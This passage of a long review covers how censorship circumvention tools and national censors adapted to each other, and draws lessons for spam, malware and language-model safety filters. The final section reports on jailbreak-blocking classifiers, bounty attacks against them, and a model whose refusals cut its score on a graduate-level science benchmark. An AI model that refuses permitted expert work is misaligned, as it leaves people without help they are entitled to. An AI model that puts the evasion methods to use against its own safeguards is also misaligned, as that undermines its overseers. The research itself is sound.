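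| July 2022: Russia adopts another rule against Snowflake | February 2023: Snowflake's developers remove the trait | 7 months |
| March 30, 2026: Russia blocks Snowflake by a new rule | April 16, 2026: the Tor Project announces an updated proxy | 17 days |

Evaders mostly adapted within weeks or months, while China took more than a year to counter a disguise that worked. This comparison makes the evaders look faster than they were, because it includes only tools whose developers found a fix and wrote about it, and leaves out tools that censors blocked for good.

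### Servers that stay silent

In 2012 Ethiopia and China were both recognising Tor by its list of encryption methods. That February Tor's developers announced obfsproxy, which made the traffic look random. China could still detect the early random-looking transports, obfs2 and obfs3, by probing servers, because a censor that knew the protocol could get an answer from the server.

Developers responded with probe-resistant proxies such as obfs4 and Shadowsocks. The user's program has to prove that it knows a secret, which the user received with the server's address. The server doesn't answer anyone who can't prove this.

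This silence was itself a distinguishing trait. Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow (2020), in *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies*, studied five such protocols, used by Tor, Lantern, Psiphon, Telegram and Shadowsocks. They collected 433,286 combinations of server address and port that people on a university network had contacted, and sent each one messages in common protocols and some random bytes. About 94% sent something back. Most of the proxies also differed from the other silent servers in when they closed the connection, because each program first read a characteristic amount of data.

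The test for obfs4 flagged only two of the 433,286 servers. The test for Psiphon's protocol flagged eight, and Psiphon's developers confirmed that seven were theirs. But Telegram's proxy never closed the connection, and neither do thousands of other servers, so its test flagged more than 3,000. Frolov and colleagues therefore advised the other developers to keep failed connections open too, so that their servers would behave like many others.

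Psiphon's developers released a fix on May 13, 2019, followed by obfs4's on June 21, Outline's on September 4 and Lantern's on October 31. Researchers had warned the developers before any block forced them to act, yet the four fixes for much the same flaw came out over 171 days. The fixes removed the characteristic amount of data that had identified the servers, but some servers could still be identified by their timing.

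China began its two-stage detection of Shadowsocks in the same month as the first of these fixes. On June 11, Free Beer (2019) passed on rumours in *Future of Traffic obfusication*, a post to a Tor mailing list, that the firewall was detecting some Shadowsocks servers, and added that nobody knew for sure how. Free Beer suggested that it might be measuring randomness or picking out the addresses of cheap hosting companies. Both were good guesses, since the firewall was measuring the length and randomness of the first data packet, and its 2021 rules did concentrate on hosting companies. But developers needed more than guesses to redesign the protocol, and Shadowsocks servers did not work reliably in China again until September 2020.

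### Ten weeks to a first fix

The best-documented response is to the blocking that began on November 6, 2021. Wu and colleagues published details of the blocking ten days later and spent the next two months working out its rules. On January 13, 2022, they shared a fix with a group of developers, and by the next day Shadowsocks-rust, V2Ray and Sagernet included it as an option.

The fix changed the first few bytes of a connection so that the firewall's rules exempted it. It required a small change to the user's program and none to the server, which is probably why three developers could adopt it within a day. Wu and colleagues called it a stopgap. The firewall could ignore the opening bytes and judge the rest, or probe the server to check whether it ran the protocol those bytes suggested. The fix was reportedly still working on February 14, 2023, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that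 simple measures can succeed against a censor with limited resources.

In October 2022 they released another change, which shifted the balance of ones and zeros throughout a packet and made it at most about 18% longer. Because the change affected the whole packet, a censor could not get around it by ignoring the start.

Other tools were slower. Outline's developers adopted a customisable version of the first fix on October 25, 2022, 353 days after the blocking began. By January 2023 they reported that the number of Outline servers sharing usage statistics had doubled. Iran was also blocking fully encrypted traffic, and a circumvention service there said it went from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users after turning on Outline's fix. Both figures come from people who ran the tools.

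### Snowflake's fingerprints

Snowflake's data connections open with a handshake in DTLS, a relative of TLS. Volunteers can run a Snowflake proxy in a browser or as a standalone program. The standalone program and the user's software both build the handshake with a library called Pion, which does a few things differently from the major browsers. Russia has used such differences against Snowflake at least four times.

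On December 1, 2021, some Russian internet providers blocked most ways of reaching Tor. They identified Snowflake by a field that Pion mistakenly included in one message. A tester worked this out and posted a modified version of Snowflake, dated December 8, in the forum thread *OONI reports of Tor blocking in certain ISPs since 2021-12-01* (2021). The official fix reached users in new Tor Browser releases within a few weeks. Snowflake's users in Russia grew from about 400 to over 4,000 that month, as people switched to it after their other routes to Tor failed.

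Researchers had described this field in 2020, and Snowflake's developers had left it in place. They later argued that a small project never has time for everything, and that fixing every known flaw in advance means working against blocks that may never come. This argument is reasonable for the first incident, which did little harm. It is harder to accept for the rule that appeared in July 2022, which detected an optional message that Pion sent and the major browsers did not. The 2020 research had described that message too, but the developers removed it only in February 2023, and said they regretted the delay.

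Between those two episodes, in May 2022, testers reported a blocking rule based on the contents of the field in a different message, though Snowflake kept working for them. By July, when the developers had a test version of a fix, the rule had disappeared, perhaps because it blocked too much ordinary traffic or too little of Snowflake's.

Protests began in Iran in September 2022, and as the government tightened its controls, Iran's share of Snowflake's users rose from 1% to 67% in four days. The number of users collapsed on October 4 because Iran had started blocking the TLS fingerprint of the connection that Snowflake uses to find a volunteer. The developers had already written a disguise for this fingerprint but had not turned it on by default. Turning it on took a small change to a setting, but users had to wait for new releases of the Tor Browser and the mobile app Orbot.

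Russia began targeting DTLS again in 2026. According to a summary by Lantern (2026), the developer of another circumvention tool, nearly every test connection succeeded from November 2025 until March 29. Blocking began the next day, and almost all connections through standard proxies failed overnight. Lantern also reports that a user in Russia had found the explanation by April 5. Every failed connection had the same fingerprint, while the one connection with a different fingerprint ran at full speed, so the censor was not simply blocking the volunteers' addresses.

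On April 16 the Tor Project (2026) told volunteers that the separate proxy program would now vary its fingerprint and imitate others by default. Only volunteers running that program had to update, because browser-based proxies had not been blocked. Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money to run one of Snowflake's bridges, reported that use of the bridge stayed stable in April, apart from a probable effect of the block at the start of the month. Its figure covers all countries, so it doesn't show how completely users in Russia recovered.

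### What sets the pace

Developers of circumvention tools can respond quickly only if they can quickly work out what triggered a block, and the censor's method of blocking affects how hard that is. Because the Great Firewall's 2021 system blocked connections in real time, researchers could change one feature of a message, send it again and see whether the connection was blocked. The earlier system blocked a server only after several stages of probing, which probably made it harder to trace the block to one feature of the traffic.

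Partial blocks are also hard to diagnose. In November 2024, most Snowflake connections from a test machine in Russia were failing to complete, according to the Tor Project's *Snowflake partially blocked in Russia 2024-11* (2024). The developers first blamed outdated settings, but the failures continued after they updated the settings. In Turkmenistan, where Snowflake has never had more than a few dozen users, volunteer testers are difficult to reach, and the developers needed a long time to undo even part of the blocking.

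A censor has less evidence to learn from when a disguise works, because the connections it misses look like ordinary traffic. But most developers publish their tools' source code, so the firewall's operators could have found the January 2022 fix as soon as it appeared. The fix still worked 13 months later, probably for some reason other than ignorance, such as the resources a better rule would need or the extra mistakes it would make.

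The blog post *GFW Technical Review 14* attributes the difference in speed to organisation. It argues that a single developer can publish a patch within weeks, while new firewall technology needs research, funding, testing and a gradual rollout, which can take years. The post offers no data, but its account fits the long intervals in China. Russia has been faster, using three different rules against Snowflake between December 2021 and July 2022, presumably because loading a new pattern onto installed equipment is much easier than building a new system. Roskomnadzor's machine-learning filter, by contrast, is part of a programme that runs from 2026 to 2028.

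Political events can make a censor move within days, at least if it accepts a crude rule. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and around February 26 its filtering equipment began dropping all connections to other countries that used QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May 2022 and July 2023, two to 17 months after the complete block began, Russia replaced it with a more precise one that depended on the name of the site being visited. In the meantime, QUIC traffic from Russia to Cloudflare had fallen by 46%, according to Lantern's summary of the paper.

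Russia still uses broad rules. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* (2026) reports that authorities have been blocking the three most popular VPN protocols since December 2025. China's 2021 rules were also broad, and they appeared two days before a Central Committee meeting. The timing could be a coincidence, or the censor could have held back a finished system until it was wanted.

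Evaders can do little against a shutdown. Iran cut off most internet access on January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, and kept it off for about two and a half weeks. Snowflake Daily Operations reported that the number of users on Snowflake's bridge tripled in six days as that shutdown ended. Another began on February 28, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and was still in force more than two months later. By then Iran had restored access to a few destinations, but not enough for Snowflake to work. The shutdowns that earlier researchers had found lasted only days or weeks, which had reassured circumvention designers.

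### Precise rules break easily

Many of the quick fixes worked because the censor's rule depended on a single detail. Wails and colleagues had the same problem when they hand-tuned their decision tree to match obfs4. The tuned tree calculated how randomness should vary between packets if every byte were random, and compared each flow with the result. Among other things, it also checked whether the most common packet size was the largest the network allowed, as is typical of obfs4.

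With these checks, the classifier could tolerate circumvention traffic about a thousand times rarer, but its recall fell from 98% to 47%. The tuned version had the better F1 score whenever there were more than 37 ordinary flows for each obfs4 flow. Its recall against the altered obfs4 was zero.

Adding conditions to a rule can make it more precise, but it also gives a tool's developers more ways to evade it. Suppose a rule has three independent conditions, each met by all of a tool's flows and 10% of ordinary flows. A censor that uses one condition has a break-even point of 10. A censor that requires all three has a false-positive rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and a break-even point of 1,000. But the tool's developers need to change only one of the three traits to reduce the rule's recall to zero.

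A censor that acts on any discrepancy collects the false positives of every test it runs. If it avoids them by requiring several traits at once, the evader needs to change only one of those traits to escape detection. This reverses the advantage that Houmansadr and colleagues described in *The Parrot is Dead*, where the censor needs only one discrepancy to detect an imitation.

China's 2021 rules have the same structure, although they are far from precise. Each of the five exemptions spares some ordinary traffic, but evaders can also use it to avoid being blocked, which is how the January 2022 fix worked.

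A censor can recover by learning from examples of the new traffic. Wails and colleagues trained a neural network on the altered protocol, and it caught every flow with a false-positive rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.29% for ordinary obfs4. Its break-even point is therefore about 1,400, four times that of obfs4. However, the most successful version read up to 5,000 packets of each flow, so a censor using it would have to store much more data and decide later. The network also needed examples of the altered protocol, which a censor can collect only after the evader makes the change.

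### Disguises trained against classifiers

Evaders can use machine learning too. Instead of waiting for a block, they can train a program to alter traffic until a classifier mistakes it for something else. Amoeba, published in 2023, learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever the classifier got the answer wrong. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, tested a newer method, NetGuise, alongside it. (This Wu is Binghui Wu, not the Mingshi Wu who led the study of the Great Firewall.)

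The classifiers in the test judged a connection by the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets. NetGuise could enlarge or delay packets, but it could not shrink, remove or reorder them. It could add at most 30% more data and 50% more delay. It had no access to the censor's classifier and learned from substitute classifiers that the researchers had trained on separate traffic. To succeed, it had to make a connection look like one particular type of permitted traffic, such as video streaming.

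With these limits, NetGuise fooled four classifiers 82% to 86% of the time on average, on collections of video, mobile and VPN traffic. Amoeba did so 62% to 74% of the time, and it had to keep querying a classifier as it ran. On unaltered traffic, all four classifiers had F1 scores above 92 out of 100.

But these results assume that the program sees all 30 packets before it alters the first one. A real tool has to send each packet without knowing what comes next. When the researchers imposed this condition, NetGuise's success rate dropped to 33% on the VPN traffic and 5.6% on the mobile traffic, and Amoeba's to 14% and 1.6%. NetGuise did better at merely avoiding recognition, getting a flow classified as any type other than its own 56% of the time on the VPN traffic and 42% on the mobile traffic. Avoiding recognition would be enough against a censor that blocks only what it recognises, but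 not against one that permits only a short list of protocols, as Iran did in 2020.

The researchers then let both sides adapt for four rounds on the VPN traffic. In each round the censor trained a new classifier on its original data plus NetGuise's latest altered flows, labelled with their true types. NetGuise then retrained from scratch. Its success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after one round, and then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5% over the next three. Amoeba's fell from about 60% to 31.6% after one round and to about 17% after four.

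Retraining clearly helps the censor, but each round helped less than the one before. The experiment made NetGuise's task easier by letting it see all 30 packets in advance, so 43.5% is an upper limit on what it could achieve in practice. The researchers did not repeat the four rounds with packets sent one at a time. Their censor also received correctly labelled examples every round, which a real censor would have to produce by running the tool itself.

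Having the classifier examine more packets was more effective than retraining it. When it used 100 packets and NetGuise still altered only the first 30, NetGuise's success rate fell to 26.1%, and the classifier remained as accurate on ordinary traffic as before. A tool could also alter later packets, though, which the test did not cover. Restricting the classifier to packet direction, which NetGuise could not change, cut the success rate to 2.7%. But the classifier's score on unaltered traffic fell from 97 to 41.5, so it had become hard to fool mainly by discarding most of the information it used to tell types of traffic apart.

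None of these tests used a realistic base rate. Each classifier chose among a handful of traffic types, and the researchers did not measure how many ordinary flows it would wrongly block on a national network. They warn that a censor who retrains a classifier to catch altered traffic may also start flagging the legitimate traffic it resembles.

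## What false positives cost and who bears the cost

Nobody has measured how much a mistaken block harms any government, so researchers have modelled how a censor would behave at different levels of tolerance for such mistakes. Several governments have also blocked traffic so broadly that the damage and their response became public.

### A model of the censor's tolerance

Elahi, Murdoch and Goldberg (2014), in *Censorship Resistance*, modelled censorship as a game between a censor and the distributor of a circumvention tool. The distributor moves first and decides which popular protocols the tool will imitate and how much of its traffic to send over each. The censor then gets a copy of the tool and works out the proportions. The imitation is so good that the censor must either block all of a protocol's traffic, including ordinary traffic, or leave the protocol alone.

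The censor picks whichever combination gives it the highest utility:

U = 100 − 200 × (1 − e^(C × ((100 − t) / D + f)))

Here t is the percentage of the tool's traffic that the censor blocks, and f is the percentage of other traffic that it blocks by mistake. Utility is 100 when the censor blocks all of the tool's traffic and nothing else, and it falls towards −100 as errors of either kind grow. The constants C and D represent the censor's tolerance of false positives and of missed traffic. (This C is not the loss per ordinary flow that the same letter stood for in the earlier inequality.)

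C is negative and multiplies the whole sum of errors, so it changes how dissatisfied the censor is but not which option it prefers. That preference depends on D, because missing D percentage points of the tool's traffic is as bad for the censor as blocking one percentage point of ordinary traffic. The censor therefore blocks a protocol when the share of the tool's traffic that uses it, divided by D, exceeds the share of ordinary traffic that uses it.

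In the paper's example, the tool can imitate the six largest kinds of traffic in a survey of American networks, led by YouTube with 13.25% of the traffic and HTTP with 8.47%. A censor that fears mistakes has at least one "critical" protocol, which it would leave open even if all of the tool's traffic used it. By the formula, YouTube is critical for any censor with a D above about 7.5. Against such a censor, the distributor sends everything over YouTube, and all of it gets through.

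A censor with a D of 0.75 cares much more about missed traffic, and no protocol is critical to it. The distributor's best plan is to put 95% of the traffic on YouTube and 5% on HTTP. The censor blocks YouTube, because 95 / 0.75 is far more than 13.25, but leaves HTTP open, because 5 / 0.75 is 6.7, less than 8.47. As a result, 5% of the tool's traffic gets through. With a D of 1.75, the best plan spreads the traffic evenly over five protocols. The censor blocks all of them except YouTube, so 20% gets through.

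These percentages are rough, because the simulation moved traffic in steps of five points and finer steps would let more through in both cases. The model measures the tool's traffic as a percentage, so the censor cares as much about a tool with ten users as about one with ten million. It also makes the cost of blocking a protocol proportional to the protocol's popularity. Elahi and colleagues knew that people tolerate some blocks more readily than others. They also suspected that the real cost might stay flat up to some threshold and then rise sharply, and that a censor might not know its own threshold.

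### The sums for the Great Firewall

Censors can block a protocol only part of the time. China's 2021 rules against fully encrypted traffic apply only to certain addresses, and they block about 26% of qualifying connections to them. Wu and colleagues estimated that the rules would block 0.6% of ordinary connections if the firewall applied them everywhere.

The table shows what that rate means for a million ordinary connections, assuming the rules catch every circumvention connection they examine. The last row is a hypothetical example in which λ is 1,000 overall and the rented servers covered by the rules receive 90% of circumvention connections but only 2% of ordinary ones.

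| Rules applied to | λ | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 14% |
| All connections | 10,000 | 100 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| A random 26.3% of connections | 1,000 | 263 | 1,578 | 14% |
| All connections to rented servers | 1,000 | 900 | 120 | 88% |

A censor that applied the rules everywhere at λ = 1,000 would make six mistaken blocks for each correct one. Sampling cuts the damage to about a quarter but leaves precision at 14%. Restricting the rules to rented servers raises precision sharply, with fewer than one mistaken block for every seven correct ones in the illustration. The real ratio could be better or worse, because nobody has published the share of Chinese circumvention traffic that goes to these servers or the false-positive rate on the ordinary traffic they receive.

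Sampling also reduces the number of blocked connections more than the number of people affected. If each connection independently has a 26.3% chance of being blocked, a program that opens ten connections to the same server has a 95% chance of having at least one blocked. Someone who uses a wrongly flagged program all day therefore benefits little from the firewall ignoring about three connections in four.

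The wrongly flagged connections in the campus recording give some idea of who such people are. Those with the most common opening usually went to a port that chat programs often use. Another opening, which appeared 32,000 times, consisted of one unprintable byte followed by the letters "Swarm", sent to the port that Windows computers use to share updates with one another. The firewall would have exempted these connections if the first byte had been printable.

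In China, false positives harm people who use unusual programs to reach rented foreign servers, and the mostly small operators who rent those servers. This causes the state little trouble, because few of the people harmed are likely to have any influence over it.

### Iran in 2012

On February 9, 2012, two days before the anniversary of its revolution, Iran began interfering with TLS on much of its network. The equipment recognised the start of a TLS handshake and interrupted it, according to *Iran partially blocks encrypted network traffic* (phobos, 2012), a post on the Tor Project's blog. The block was partial and did not cover the whole country, and most Tor users in Iran could still connect on February 10.

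Gmail, Yahoo Mail and Hotmail came back on February 13, after four days. Associated Press (2012) cited the semiofficial Mehr agency's figure of more than 30 million people affected. That would be about nine in ten of Iran's roughly 33 million internet users at the time, which is hard to reconcile with a partial block.

The Tor Project's *2012 February Monthly Report* (2012) suggested that Iran was aiming at popular sites such as Gmail and Facebook, and that Tor was collateral damage because its traffic looked like TLS. If so, the episode is weak evidence of how much damage Iran would accept to stop circumvention. The same report recorded that Tor's developers had expected the block to ease within days, once the immediate political pressure passed. It did, so the anniversary explains why the block was short at least as well as the damage does.

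Later events also count against cost as the explanation. About a week later Iran blocked email again and this time stopped VPNs completely, according to Dawn's *Iran squeezes Internet tighter* (2012). An Iranian parliamentary official said banks relied on the blocked protocol to exchange information securely. The website of an influential member of parliament complained, and a reformist newspaper accused the authorities of "playing with the nerves of Internet users". Protests from inside the establishment after the first block had not prevented a second, harsher one.

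In a similar case that month, an internet provider in Kazakhstan began blocking TLS connections and several types of VPN. The Tor Project reported that the block affected businesses and private users equally.

### Russia against Telegram in 2018

Russia's attempt to block Telegram harmed bystanders far more, and for much longer. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking the messaging app on April 16, 2018, after Telegram refused to give the security services its encryption keys. Roskomnadzor blocked whole networks belonging to Amazon and Google because it believed Telegram was using them to get around the ban. The Moscow Times' *Russian Tech Firms Rebuke Regulator Over Telegram Ban* (2018) put the total at almost 18 million blocked addresses by April 27.

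Courthouse News reported that online language schools, car dealerships and other businesses had told reporters their services were down. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) listed dozens of disrupted services, from cinema ticket sales to a dentist's scanner, though Meduza could not confirm that the blocking had caused each failure. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility at first, but by early May it admitted that it had disrupted 400 websites.

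Telegram still worked for most Russians. In the model of Elahi and colleagues, only a censor with a very small D would choose a block that stops so little of its target traffic and so much other traffic. But the damage may also have been useful to Roskomnadzor, which was pressing Google and Amazon to cooperate against Telegram and gained leverage by disrupting their customers. A censor that wants to put pressure on a company gains something from each mistaken block, whereas the collateral damage defence assumes that mistaken blocks hurt the censor.

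How quickly Russia reversed a block depended on whom it harmed. Late in April, the addresses of Twitter, Facebook and two large Russian companies, the search engine Yandex and the social network VKontakte, appeared on the register of banned sites and were removed two hours later, The Moscow Times reported. Roskomnadzor did not release 3.7 million Google addresses, about a fifth of the total, until May 8, according to Meduza's *Russia’s federal censor unblocks several million Google IP addresses* (2018).

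Another 2.7 million addresses, belonging to Amazon, stayed blocked until January 2019. TASS's *Russian media watchdog unblocks 2.7 mln IP addresses belonging to Amazon* quotes the regulator's explanation that Telegram had stopped using them "a long time ago". The block made it hard for some owners of Ariston boilers and water heaters to control them over the internet. This harm was not enough to get the block removed, even after it had stopped helping the censor.

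### Allow-lists and shutdowns in Iran

A censor that uses an allow-list blocks everything it has not approved, as Iran did for a time in 2020 when it permitted only three protocols. In a complete shutdown, the censor blocks every connection, so its false-positive rate is 100% and its precision equals the share of circumvention in all traffic, about 0.1% at λ = 1,000.

Iran used to limit such damage. During the protests of September 2022, it shut down mobile networks at night, for about 100 hours in all, but kept fixed lines running. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) explains that this did less economic and political damage than a full blackout would have. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, Iran permitted only certain protocols on both fixed and mobile networks. International traffic fell by about 90% for roughly two weeks.

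The shutdown that began on January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, was even harsher. The authorities cut international connections and, at first, much of the National Information Network, the state-run domestic network that Iranian banks and government services depend on. Even the special SIM cards that give privileged users unfiltered access stopped working. According to Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026), the communications minister put the cost at about 5 trillion tomans a day, or 90 trillion over 18 days. About 10 million livelihoods depended on the digital economy, and online businesses could survive an estimated 20 days offline.

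Filterwatch, a group that monitors Iran's internet, argues that these losses pushed the government to replace the blackout with an allow-list. Iranians could again reach Google, Gmail, Google Maps, GitHub, ChatGPT and the PlayStation network, while most other foreign services stayed blocked. On January 27, traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. The timing is consistent with a threshold, since the government eased the blackout just before the 20 days ran out.

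The next shutdown broke that pattern. It began on February 28, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until May 26. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) counts 86 days, and DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) counts 88. Both counts are more than four times as long as online businesses were supposed to be able to bear. Military need can explain only part of the shutdown's length, because it continued for almost seven weeks after the April 8 ceasefire.

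*From War to Sovereignty* (2026), a report by IODA, an internet-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, cites an estimate by the fact-checking group FactNameh that the economy lost about $40 million a day. Over 86 days that comes to about $3.4 billion. The estimate may be far off, but even a much smaller loss would greatly exceed what a classifier's occasional mistakes could cause.

The two shutdowns differed in whom they affected. In mid-April the government launched "Internet Pro", which gave approved businesses and state bodies access to the global internet while the public stayed cut off. By May, Filterwatch (2026) reported, people with privileged SIM cards or Internet Pro could reach foreign sites with little or no disruption. State bodies were also arguing over whether to restore everyone else's access, so the shutdown still caused political conflict, but the government had exempted many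 of the people best placed to object. This may have made the second shutdown last longer, but two shutdowns are too few to prove it, and the war is an obvious rival explanation.

These shutdowns are also imperfect evidence about classifiers. Iran was trying to stop people from communicating, and in wartime it also cited the threat of cyberattacks, so it had much more to gain than it would from blocking some proxies. The shutdowns show that a state can accept enormous damage for a goal it considers vital, but not that it would accept the same damage to catch obfs4 users.

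The recovery is hard to judge from outside Iran. After both shutdowns, scans found about 3.6 times as many Iranian hosts as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to false replies injected by equipment at Iran's international gateway. In June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported that connections were still extremely slow and that many people's VPNs no longer worked or had become too expensive.

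### Who pays

A blackout burdens people unequally. Before the 2026 war, access through circumvention tools cost Iranians about 100,000 rials per gigabyte. During the shutdown sellers charged 4 to 7 million, according to Internet Policy Review's *The price of access*, so people with money could still get online. Official access was restricted too. To use the connection at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce in January, merchants had to show a business card, register their devices' addresses and sign a promise not to misuse it, and it worked only in certain parts of the building.

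A classifier's mistakes are less visible than a shutdown, but they also affect some people much more than others. The classifiers that Wails and colleagues tested did much worse on rarely used ports, so the harm falls on people whose programs look unfamiliar, and a low average false-positive rate is a poor guide to their risk.

Russian experts expect businesses to be among the main victims of the machine-learning filter that Roskomnadzor has added to its equipment. Dmitry Kuteynikov of RKS Global, a group that studies internet censorship, said the filter could block corporate VPNs and cloud services by mistake, according to The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026) ("Roskomnadzor spent 2 billion rubles on AI for VPN blocking"). Alexey Lukatsky of the security company Positive Technologies expected the filter to become a bottleneck and irritate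 users. When the digital ministry's proposal to find VPNs with AI became public in October, experts warned that mistaken blocks were especially likely in the early stages, according to Meduza.

These are forecasts, and Roskomnadzor has published no error rates to check them against. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, points out that a company would struggle to find out why its connections were failing, because the regulator does not publish a full list of the protocols it blocks or the criteria for detecting them. A firm that cannot tell a mistaken block from an ordinary network fault has nothing specific to complain about, so the secrecy reduces the consequences of mistakes for the censor, whatever its purpose.

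The regulator also has money to keep refining the system. Russia's budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering, more than 25 times the cost of the new filter.

### When the cost restrains a censor

A censor's gain from a correct block and its loss from a mistaken one both vary. A protest or a war raises the gain, sometimes enormously. The censor can lower the loss by exempting the banks, officials and large companies whose complaints it would have to answer.

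False positives restrain a censor most when times are ordinary, the censor cannot tell circumvention from traffic that influential people need, and those people can see at once who is to blame. Most of these conditions held when Russia blocked Yandex and VKontakte and reversed itself in two hours. The restraint is much weaker when the victims are scattered and cannot prove what happened to them, as with boiler owners or users of an obscure program.

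A circumvention tool that relies on collateral damage will therefore probably lose its protection in a crisis. Elahi and colleagues noticed that Iran's TLS blocks in 2012 came when access to an anonymous network mattered most.

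## How far the lessons apply to other classifiers that face adversaries

The record of classifiers used for censorship suggests four lessons that could carry over to spam filters, malware detectors and the filters on language models: reporting precision at the true base rate, testing against an opponent who adapts, expecting highly specific rules to break first, and pooling weak evidence over time. Evidence from other fields supports all four to some degree, but censorship is an unusual setting for a classifier, and parts of the lessons depend on conditions peculiar to it.

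### Calls for realistic opponents

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made similar points about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in network traffic. Machine learning was succeeding in many fields, yet network operators hardly ever used it to look for unfamiliar attacks. Sommer and Paxson blamed the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of ordinary traffic and the difficulty of sound evaluation, among other things. They advised designers to keep a detector's scope narrow, as the Great Firewall's operators did with their 2021 rules.

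A later critique came from within machine learning. Researchers had found that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object, and many papers proposed defences. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most of these papers studied toy games unconnected to any real threat. Few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to avoid an automatic copyright check, but viewers will accept a visibly altered picture if they can still watch the fight.

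Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state what the attacker wants and knows, which inputs the attacker can produce, who moves first and whether the game repeats. In these terms, an evader can send any traffic that still delivers its payload and can query the censor's classifier without limit. Any wrong label is enough unless the censor uses an allow-list. A defender who can collect examples of a fixed attack can train a classifier on them, but one who moves first has to withstand attacks that nobody has devised yet.

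Researchers often attack a classifier by computing gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that attackers outside the laboratory don't do this. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients.

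More recent work largely agrees. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that intruders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model. Researchers can also overrate attacks, as they do detectors. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on live cloud image classifiers. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but common evaluation mistakes had inflated such figures.

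Developers of circumvention tools found their fixes by trial and error, without gradients, and opponents who work this way can still be dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would use random trials to follow much the same strategy as an attacker with them. How easily an attacker can try things probably matters more to a defender than how sophisticated the attacker's mathematics is.

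### Precision at the true base rate

Filters on language models are a good recent test of the base-rate lesson because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published error rates from real users' conversations. Its constitutional classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce answers its safeguards should prevent. They screen for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are trained on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with.

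The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an updated version that raised refusals by 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version increased the computing power needed by 23.7%, while its successor increases it by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

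The compute saving comes from a two-stage design, similar in principle to the one China used against Tor in 2011. A first check that needs very little compute screens every exchange, and a more compute-intensive classifier judges only the suspicious ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that the first check can tolerate many false positives because it refuses nothing by itself. In an intermediate version, this check passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

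Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% figure as the share of all traffic that the system flagged. It comes from a month of real traffic, so it is more informative than a benchmark score, but such a low rate doesn't guarantee high precision. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

A less precise tool shows the effect of the base rate more clearly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On the model Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful and a million are not, so that λ is 1,000. The method would flag 780 of the harmful conversations and 10,000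 of the others, and its precision would be

780 / (780 + 10,000) ≈ 7%

The value of λ is only an illustration, and the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own. Still, a filter with these rates that refused everything it flagged would mostly refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues instead use the assessments, which include priority scores, to guide human review. Their method caught 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated high-priority, and since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A reviewer can start with the most serious flags, and a mistaken flag takes some of the reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy, but nobody is refused an answer. The precision a classifier needs therefore depends on what happens after a flag.

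An average false-positive rate can also hide who the mistakes affect most, as it did on the campus network that Wails and colleagues studied. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers counted the model's refusals as failures, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%. A scientist could therefore run into the safeguards often while most users hardly noticed them.

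### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated seven of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Anthropic therefore runs a programme that pays people for successful attacks on its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's summary of the same work.

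| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that sees both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
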